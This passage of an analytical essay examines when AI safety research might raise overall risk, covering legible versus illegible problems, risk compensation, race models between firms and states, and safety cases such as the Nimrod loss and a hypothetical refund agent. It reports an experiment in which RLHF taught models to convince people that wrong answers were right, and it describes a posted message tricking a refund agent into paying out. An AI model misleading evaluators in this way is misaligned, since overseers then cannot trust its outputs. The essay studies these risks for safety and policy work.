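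The dated example can include this possibility. Suppose a company that doesn't wait will release the AI in year 3 whatever happens. Solving the legible problem by then prevents two years of use with it unsolved, and the illegible problem stays unsolved for five years either way. If the company does wait, the same work adds two years of use with the illegible problem unsolved. Let h be the probability that the company waits, and let r(L) and r(I) be the yearly risks from leaving the legible and illegible problems unsolved. The extra work does more harm than good if

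h × r(I) > (1 − h) × r(L).

If the two problems are equally dangerous, the work is harmful only if the company is more likely than not to wait. If the legible problem is three times as dangerous as the other, the probability that the company waits has to be above 75% for the work to be harmful.

Companies' records don't justify that much confidence. They have held models back over problems they recognised, but Anthropic has weakened its promise to do so when competitors are close behind. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* said the post had made them care slightly less about preventing AI from helping people to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That could be a serious mistake if companies would release an AI that could give this help without good safeguards.

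Even if leaders understand a problem and have a solution, they may not want to use it. A commenter on Dai's list argued that AI companies wouldn't adopt a correct theory of ethics if given one, because the market rewards them for building something else. Another replied that the companies would gladly accept a way to keep control of AI, since losing control could kill them too. Dai is unsure how much of the trouble comes from ignorance and how much from conflicting interests. If conflicting interests are the main obstacle, making problems legible will achieve less than he hopes.

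### Legible problems as stepping stones

Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly as preparation for harder alignment problems. In a footnote, Dai restates this defence as the claim that keeping future AI aligned as it becomes more powerful is a less legible problem than aligning today's models, but that researchers may have to solve the more legible problem first. Dai questions how promising this route is and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

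If solving the legible problem only lets researchers start on the illegible one, solving it sooner doesn't shorten the time people use the AI with the illegible problem unsolved. Suppose the illegible problem takes three more years to solve. Solving the legible problem in year 3 instead of year 5 brings both the release and the second solution forward by two years, so people still use the AI for three years with the illegible problem unsolved. The early work shortens that period only if it also helps researchers solve the illegible problem faster, for example by giving them better tools or more experience.

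One commenter argued that the best time to work on a problem is when it becomes legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments and test solutions. Dai compared problems assuming they were equally easy to make progress on, but legible ones tend to be easier. Another commenter pointed out that legibility often increases gradually, and that trying to solve a partly legible problem is a good way to make it clearer.

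Work on a legible problem can also show that the problem remains unsolved. If researchers keep finding ways around every defence against jailbreaks, their results are a reason for more caution. Dai's argument assumes that the work succeeds, or at least that leaders think it has.

### Fixes that hide other problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shares some of Dai's concern but has a different explanation for it. He says people often make progress on legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. (Another commenter under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* credits this point to "JohnW".)

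An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) supports him. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on programming problems and on questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on the programming problems. A method for detecting deliberately planted deception from a model's internals did not reliably detect this unintended kind.

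In the dated example, suppose that a fix for the legible problem hides the illegible one and so delays its solution from year 8 to year 10. If the company still releases the AI in year 5, people use it with the illegible problem unsolved for five years instead of three. So Wentworth's worry doesn't depend on whether leaders wait.

The evidence for this worry is limited, because people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The experiment also made the problem more legible by measuring it. Researchers can address the worry by being careful about how they solve legible problems, without leaving those problems alone. For instance, they can use an output filter, which doesn't train the model to be more convincing.

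Wentworth is suspicious of Dai's own explanation, that safety work does harm by giving people unfounded confidence. The general form of this argument is that nobody should make a good change because someone predicts that people will respond to it badly. The same argument could be made against better brakes, because drivers may speed up, or against almost any improvement. The usual reply is that "good things are good", though Wentworth doesn't fully endorse it.

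Dai answers that people who make AI more capable could defend themselves in the same way, since a more capable AI also does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth sees a difference of degree, because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous and the harm from their work depends less on other people's bad decisions.

Dai is right that we can't ignore how people respond. But the prediction needs evidence in each case, and his post doesn't estimate how long any particular legible problem would delay a release. Without such an estimate, we have little reason to oppose a safety technique just because it solves a visible problem.

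### Earlier versions of the argument

Dai was surprised that nobody had pointed him to an earlier explicit statement of his argument. One commenter then suggested a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris asked what technical research he could do now to improve a company's alignment plan for when it is about to deploy a transformative AI and less careful rivals are close behind. The commenter took this to mean working on problems that companies don't yet recognise but will by then. On this reading, Shlegeris and Dai both favour neglected problems, but Dai is more pessimistic about whether companies will recognise the philosophical ones in time.

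An earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closer to Dai's conclusion. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that nobody would buy because it occasionally kills babies. Safety research that fixes this fault makes the robot profitable, and the company may then expect its next, more powerful system to be safe too. The essay argues that the value of such research depends on whether AI becomes safer gradually or stays about equally likely to cause a catastrophe until researchers make a breakthrough.

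Partial progress on safety is most dangerous when it leads people to deploy AI but leaves most of the risk in place. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone deploys a very powerful AI, and a 90% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 27%. If research doubles the chance of deployment to 60% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 85%, the overall risk rises to 51%. If the same research instead lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%, the overall risk falls to 24%.

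In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) accept that developers will use an AI in more cases once its risks are lower. They count this as one way alignment work can speed up capabilities research, because wider use brings in money for the next model. They also describe four ways such work can backfire, two of which directly concern deployment.

Guest and colleagues describe a *false sense of security problem*, in which a technique may make today's models safe but fail on more powerful ones, leading people to think they need fewer precautions in future. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use RLHF to make Sydney, its Bing chatbot, better behaved. Sydney's strange behaviour did little harm and made many more people aware of alignment problems. In Dai's terms, it made a problem more legible that a fix would have hidden.

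The other is the *dangerous valley problem*, in which an AI becomes safe enough for the developer to profit from it but not safe enough for society to benefit. This can happen with the electricity company if it gains 10 units from each command but bears only a tenth of the 1,000,000 units lost in each failure.

| Failure rate | Company's expected loss per command | Society's expected loss per command | Does the company deploy? | Does society benefit? |
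|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 200 | No | No |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Safety research that reduces the failure rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 makes the model ten times safer but leaves society worse off. Further research would reverse this loss, but the company has much less reason to pay for it now that it has deployed the model.

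Here Dai's remedy of making problems legible wouldn't help, because the company already understands the risk. Guest and colleagues recommend a licensing system in which a regulator can block deployments that pose more risk than society will accept. With such safeguards, they expect supporting alignment work to be highly beneficial overall.

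## When safer systems lead to more risk overall

A licensing system like the one Guest and colleagues recommend could keep out AI that does society more harm than good per use. But total harm could still grow if people used the licensed systems far more often. Premise 4, that widening the deployment set does more good than harm, therefore depends on both how safe each use becomes and how much use grows.

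Over N uses, the expected loss per use from the deployment rule, p × L, adds up to

expected harm = N × p × L.

If safety work divides a system's failure rate by k, and use then grows by a factor of m, expected harm changes by a factor of m / k. For example, if a system fails one-fifth as often, expected harm falls as long as use grows less than fivefold.

Suppose safety research reduces a system's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 uses to 1 in 50,000, so k is 5. In the table, each failure in the original setting does 1 unit of harm.

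| Situation | Uses per year | Failures per year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety work | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| Use grows to 3 million | 3 million | 60 | 60 |
| Use grows to 8 million | 8 million | 160 | 160 |
| Use grows to 3 million, and failures in the new settings cost four times as much | 3 million | 60 | 180 |

In the last row, the original million uses lead to 20 failures and 20 units of harm. The 2 million new uses lead to 40 failures, which do 4 units of harm each. Total harm rises from 100 units to 180, even though the system fails less often than it did before the safety work. Total harm would stay at 100 if each failure in the new settings did 2 units of harm instead of 4.

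Failures probably do tend to be more harmful in new settings, because the deployment rule opens low-stakes settings first. The electricity company's model, for example, would start with letters and later be used on the grid.

However, counting only the AI's own failures can exaggerate the problem, because the AI may replace something more dangerous. At the rates Waymo reports for city streets, its cars would be involved in about 7 more injury crashes over another 10 million miles. If people had driven all those miles themselves, they would have had about 38. Injury crashes fall overall if more than about 18% of the new miles replace human driving, but they could rise if most of the new passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

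### When more harm is worth accepting

People may be better off even if total harm rises. Suppose each use in the example brings 3 units of benefit and each failure does 20,000 units of harm. Before the safety work, a year's use brings 3 million units of benefit and 2 million of harm. Afterward, 8 million uses a year at the lower failure rate bring 24 million units of benefit and 3.2 million of harm. Harm rises by 60%, but the net benefit is about 20 times as large. People who bear the harm without getting any of the benefit could still reasonably object.

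This reasoning fails for an irreversible catastrophe, which would destroy everything people had before AI and everything they would have had later. An ordinary failure leaves the rest of the world intact, so the benefits of other uses can make up for it, and engineers can learn from it.

Suppose everything people value apart from AI is worth 100 units a year, and a million uses of AI a year add 1 unit. Each use has a 1 in 10 million chance of ending everything, so the end comes after ten years on average, and people can expect 101 × 10 = 1,010 units before then. If safety research makes each use five times safer and use grows eightfold, AI adds 8 units a year, but the end comes after 6.25 years on average, and people can expect only 108 × 6.25 = 675 units.

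With these numbers, the extra use would have to raise AI's contribution to about 62 units a year, more than three fifths as much as everything else people value, for people to be as well off as before the research. The answer would also change if AI protected people from other catastrophes. But letting use grow faster than safety improves is much harder to justify when the catastrophe is irreversible.

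### Risk compensation

People may also use a safer system less carefully. Suppose the electricity company's model issues 1 harmful command in 1,000, and an engineer who checks every command catches 99% of the harmful ones, so 1 command in 100,000 does harm. Researchers make the model ten times safer, and the company decides it no longer needs the engineer. Now 1 command in 10,000 does harm, ten times as many as before.

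The economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) made risk compensation well known. He studied US rules requiring carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman concluded that more dangerous driving had offset virtually all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying.

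Later research has mostly found smaller effects. A 1990 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) concluded that drivers adapt to some safety measures, but that this usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's study of American seat belt laws, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly.

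James Hedlund's review of risk compensation, *Risky Business* (2000), lists four factors that make it more likely. They apply to AI developers as follows.

| Factor | Question | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Do people know the safety measure is there? | Yes, because they usually build and test it themselves |
| Effect | Does it change anything for them? | Often, because it lowers their risk of scandals, lawsuits and lost customers |
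| Motivation | Do they have a reason to take more risk? | Yes, because wider use brings in money and rivals are close behind |
| Control | How free are they to change what they do? | Very free, except where a regulator must approve each use |

We should expect more risk compensation from AI developers than from drivers. A driver may never notice a stronger car frame and has little to gain from taking corners faster, while an AI company knows how well its new monitor works and can earn a lot by giving its agents more freedom. We can't tell from Hedlund's factors how large the difference is, though. The law can also limit risk compensation. The makers of the eye-screening system, for example, could not have legally extended it to new diseases just because they felt more confident in it.

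### A race between two states

Competition strengthens the motive to take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, model two states that race to use a dangerous new technology, such as AI for cyberwarfare. The race works like this:

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.
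2. Each state chooses whether to use the technology or wait. If it uses the technology, it chooses between the most powerful version it can build and any weaker version, which it understands better.
3. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race. It is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.
4. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can use it without any risk of disaster or failure.
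5. The race ends when one state wins or either causes a disaster.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. If the race never ends, each gets −q, where 0 < q < e < 1. Stafford and colleagues call e the *enmity* between the states, because it measures how much each would hate to lose to the other. Since e is below 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

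In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If a state uses a version one level below the best it can build, that version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows what happens as researchers make each state's most powerful version safer. The last column gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules.

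| Disaster risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Risk for the whole race |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and if they draw level, both use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the other waits, but if they draw level, both use the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
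| 6% | The same | 6% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall chance of a disaster, because both states now think the extra chance of winning is worth the danger, which neither did at 22%. Further research then lowers the chance of a disaster, but even when the risk of the most powerful version is down to 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was when neither state wanted to use that version.

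In this model, a disaster harms each state as much as before, and states take the risk because a disaster has become less likely. This differs from what economists call *moral hazard*, where someone else bears the harm, as when the electricity company passes most of its losses on to customers.

The public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the result to competitors who are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Competitors who are, as in the last three rows, can't switch to a more dangerous version, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Competitors are more likely to be in this position when enmity is high, because states that can't bear to lose will use a dangerous technology anyway. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between mild rivals than between bitter ones, although bitter rivals face at least as much risk overall.

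Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding them, partly because they fear the weapons would kill civilians by mistake or escalate a crisis. A modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to use them while the risk was still substantial. The paper suggests that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until they reduce the risk substantially, or concentrate on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

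Keeping safety results secret would be a mistake if some states were already using the technology, and researchers can't easily find out how close governments are to using it. The suggestion to improve a weaker version seems better because it doesn't require anyone to hide a fix that others may need.

Stafford and colleagues may also be too optimistic about how states behave. Their model can have several equilibria (sets of choices that neither state would want to change alone), and they concentrate on the one with the least risk, which real rivals might not reach.

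### Small improvements and large ones

Other models suggest that a small step towards safety can do harm where a large one would help. Jensen and colleagues' *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies subsidies for the computing power that AI developers need. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals is usually better than subsidising the rivals. But if the developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

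A safeguard that only careful companies adopt can also backfire by changing which company leads. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads, a reckless one has a 10% chance, and each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is 6%. A new safeguard halves the careful company's risk to 1% but slows the company enough to cut its chance of leading to 20%. The overall risk rises to 8.2%, even though one company has become safer and the other hasn't changed. If both companies had to adopt the safeguard, it would be much less likely to change which one leads.

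Safety research can also make companies more willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, while the level of capability people can handle safely rises over time. The firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, only slowing down together is stable. In between, either outcome is possible, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

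In this model, faster progress on safety favours slowing down, presumably because a pause achieves more when safety is catching up quickly. A lower hazard favours racing instead. The same research could have both effects, by making current systems less dangerous and by giving companies reason to expect further progress if they wait. Which effect is larger may depend on whether the research has solved the problem or only shown that a solution is within reach.

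*Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly concludes that when the chance of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals do, much like the players in the model behind ARIA's programme. If firms can't observe one another well, stopping becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to stop first.

In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Learning about a rival's abilities can lead competitors to take fewer risks if they are far apart, but more if they are close.

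Competition can delay deployment as well as speed it up. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may rush to be first, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. Holding back would slow the growth in exposure relevant to premise 4. It seems less likely among the leading AI companies, which have kept releasing new models within weeks of one another.

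### How much of a safety gain would AI companies give back?

Most of these models show only whether risk goes up or down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate by how much. It models three companies during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A company that slows down has more time to learn about safety before its AI becomes very dangerous.

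A company will accept another month of delay if this reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of companies, and the monthly discount rate r measures how much each company prefers an earlier payoff. Gan multiplies r by N because each company counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds. The rest of the formula covers the prize for leading the market, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize.

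With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same speed for all three companies, the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry, and the industry would accept a month's delay for a reduction in risk of only 0.25%. In the model, racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while companies under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

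Gan then makes safety research more productive and compares the risk at the companies' old speed with the risk after they adjust.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old speed | Risk after companies adjust their speed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | None |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 29% |

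The companies speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit, but risk still falls, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that it could rise. The difference makes sense because the companies in Gan's model are already racing when the safety research arrives, while the states in the first two rows of the earlier table were holding back. Safety research does the most harm in these models when it ends a period of caution, so it matters whether AI companies today are holding back because of the danger.

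OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work over safety problems, but have also kept releasing more powerful models. If safety research mostly affects work the companies would have done anyway, Gan's result is the better guide. If it removes their reason to pause, they may move towards the conditions that Stafford and colleagues' table shows as dangerous.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of control:

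- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

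Gan concludes that audits won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. But audits could persuade companies to put more effort into safety. Gan estimates what would happen if each company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%. The companies would respond by raising the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, which would leave nothing for customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, the risk would be 4%.

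A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a huge achievement, so the accord could be worth having even if it slows nobody down. Gan's model also leaves out how the audits would work. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company's board to delay an AI model. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a board that ignored the auditor might face little outside pressure.

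In the model, a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't help much either. If one company slows to the pace best for the industry, the other two cut their share of computing for capability research only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would. Anthropic's recent decision to delay its next model by six weeks tests how rivals respond, although the delay is a far smaller step than the slowdown Gan models.

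Gan calls the model's inputs illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't explain why companies would put half their computing into capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, but argues that the figure should be higher for a takeoff at full speed.

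### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and 340 people completed the experiment. Each played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

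In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also built up a risk for the player who made them:

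risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices | Average risk built up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

The last column multiplies the first two. People did take more risks when the technology was safer, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit. Between the 60% and 10% groups, k is 6 and m is about 1.15, so the average risk fell to about a fifth. This is much closer to what later road safety research found than to Peltzman's result.

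The comparison has problems, though. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they allowed for nationality and other differences between the players, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their originally planned comparison, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

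The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 70% of the time. Recklessness or restraint by one company might therefore spread to its rivals. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they warn that it doesn't show one choice caused the next.

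The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In a simple version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more detailed version, falling behind made Unsafe choices more likely after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round behavior (p = 0.113).

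### What this can establish about real companies

Stafford and colleagues describe a consistent set of circumstances in which making a technology safer makes a disaster more likely, so we can't assume that safety research always reduces risk. But we can't tell from their model whether OpenAI or the US government is in those circumstances. We would need to know how dangerous the next AI model is, how much each rival would hate to lose, and how close each is to changing its mind.

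Gan's paper has a similar limit. Gan assumes that companies put half their computing into capability research, then works out how strong the competition between them must be to explain this. As Gan largely acknowledges, the result can't be evidence that competition is why real companies hurry. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, a rule that binds everyone does much better than one company's restraint, although Gan reports that comparison only for the scenario with a 75% risk.

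The experiment measured how people behave in a 20-minute task with a few pounds at stake. Its players had no staff, customers, lawyers or regulators. They also risked only their own money, so the experiment can't show how companies treat risks to other people. It found little risk compensation, but this is weak evidence that AI companies would also compensate little, especially as Hedlund's factors suggest that these companies have more reason to compensate than most people do.

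Evidence from real deployments would be better. A company that adds a safeguard could publish how often its system failed before and after, how much use grew, and whether it also removed any human checks or entered settings where failures do more harm. Outsiders could then estimate m / k for ordinary failures. They would still have to guess how much of the growth in use the safeguard caused, because companies often release a more capable model at the same time. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no failures to count, so estimates of k will depend on risk models and indirect evidence.

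## Assurance that gives approval without safety

When a failure has never happened, the people approving an AI system must rely on an argument that it is safe. A bad argument can be worse than none, because it creates false assurance. A persuasive report might lower people's estimate of a system's failure rate from 1 in 100 uses to 1 in 10,000 while the actual rate stays at 1 in 100. The report would get the system approved for use in a setting, just as good safety research would, without making the people there any safer.

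Safetywashing, described earlier, is one way assurance can lead to approval without safety. Safety cases are a more serious example, because regulators and companies may base their approval directly on them. Engineers also have long experience of how safety cases go wrong. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

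### A safety case for a refund agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The case also has to state the environment it covers.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to read customers' messages and pay refunds without asking an employee. A short safety case might look like this.

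| Part | What the shop writes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, the agent will pay a refund that shop policy forbids in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | The claim ignores honest customers whom the agent refuses, and any private details it reveals |
| Environment | Typed requests in English, orders of up to £100, the present version of the model | The model's supplier may change it without telling the shop |
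| Argument | The agent follows the policy on past requests, and future requests will resemble them | People may try tricks on an AI that they never tried on staff |
| Evidence | The agent handled 3,000 past requests without paying one forbidden refund | The employees who marked its decisions may have missed some errors |

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean results are just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, but only if the argument holds, and the argument is the weakest part. The past customers were writing to people, so they had no reason to look for wording that fools this agent.

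As safeguards, the shop could set its payment software to block any refund above £100 and have an employee check 20 randomly chosen refunds a day. Suppose the agent normally pays 500 refunds a day, and someone posts a message online that reliably makes it pay out. If 200 extra people a day use the message, the employee will almost certainly see a case on the first day. If only 10 people a day use it, the sample will include one of them about a third of the time, so the shop will typically take three days to notice and may lose £3,000, which most shops could absorb.

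### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The fire was not caused by enemy action. It broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). A training company has reprinted his summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. Engineers created this danger in three stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

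Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and went wrong in several steps:

1. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was one of them.
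2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
3. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports.
4. The project team did not read the reports carefully either. It signed them off too, and afterwards rated H73 as "Tolerable".

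Haddon-Cave found that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record was much weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if no Nimrod had ever had such a fire in 30 years, by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as one every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half that time, which raises the possible rate to one every five years. The RAF was also now using the aircraft more heavily as they aged.

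In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Outside consultants often wrote military safety cases in back offices, sometimes without seeing the aircraft, and made them long partly to justify the bill.

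The RAF had been flying Nimrods for decades, so this safety case kept an existing setting open rather than opening a new one. It did so by giving people a reason to stop looking for the fault. It was one of seven factors that Haddon-Cave listed, along with poor design, a history of fuel leaks that people had got used to, and budget cuts. Without a safety case the aircraft might well have burned anyway, but the Ministry of Defence would have known that nobody had checked.

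### The search for confirming evidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks bad work is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Her best-known objection is that making such an argument encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects this objection with the Nimrod findings.

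A passed test is much stronger evidence that the refund agent is safe if the tester's job was to show that it is dangerous. That tester will pretend to be a customer whose parcel has gone missing twice, whereas someone who has to show that the agent is safe, even if honest, will probably collect conversations that it handled well.

Bayes' rule shows how much more:

odds of being safe after a pass = odds before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe).

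Passing many easy tests can be weaker evidence of safety than passing one hard test, such as a serious attempt to break the agent. Suppose the shop initially gives its agent a 50% chance of being safe. If a safe agent passes an easy test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent is safe to only 52%. If a safe agent also passes a hard test 99% of the time but an unsafe one passes it only 10% of the time, one pass raises the probability to 91%. Passing ten easy tests raises it to 72% at best, and to less if they all test much the same thing.

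*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Even a careful author can't be relied on to attack their own case, which is a reason to have someone else do it.

Leveson also made a much more doubtful claim, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any regulator, so comparing its accident rate with another industry's doesn't show that safety cases cause accidents. A better test would compare the same industry before and after it adopted safety cases.

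### The reply from defenders

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Professional guidance now addresses it too, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* lists a paper on avoiding bias first among its specialist topics.

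Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them but make them much shorter, have its own staff write them with the crews and mechanics, and rename them "risk cases". John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, advised that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe". Haddon-Cave endorsed this change, which makes the writer name the risks.

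The best evidence for the defenders of safety cases comes from the Nimrod itself. Two years before the crash, its safety case listed the fire hazard by number and marked it as unresolved. A careful reader could have asked about it, whereas without a safety case there might have been no list.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish safety cases, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson. People had years to read the list and didn't, because they already believed the aircraft was safe. The government's response went beyond better paperwork to include a new military aviation authority, which the defence secretary told Parliament about in December 2009 (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The ministry kept safety cases, and its manual *MASSC Issue 3* has a chapter on their pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

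### How AI researchers write safety cases

AI researchers became strongly interested in safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think these researchers have adopted the name but not enough of the method. In a typical AI safety case, the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to begin before training, for example with a decision about which weapons-related material to leave out of the training data, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

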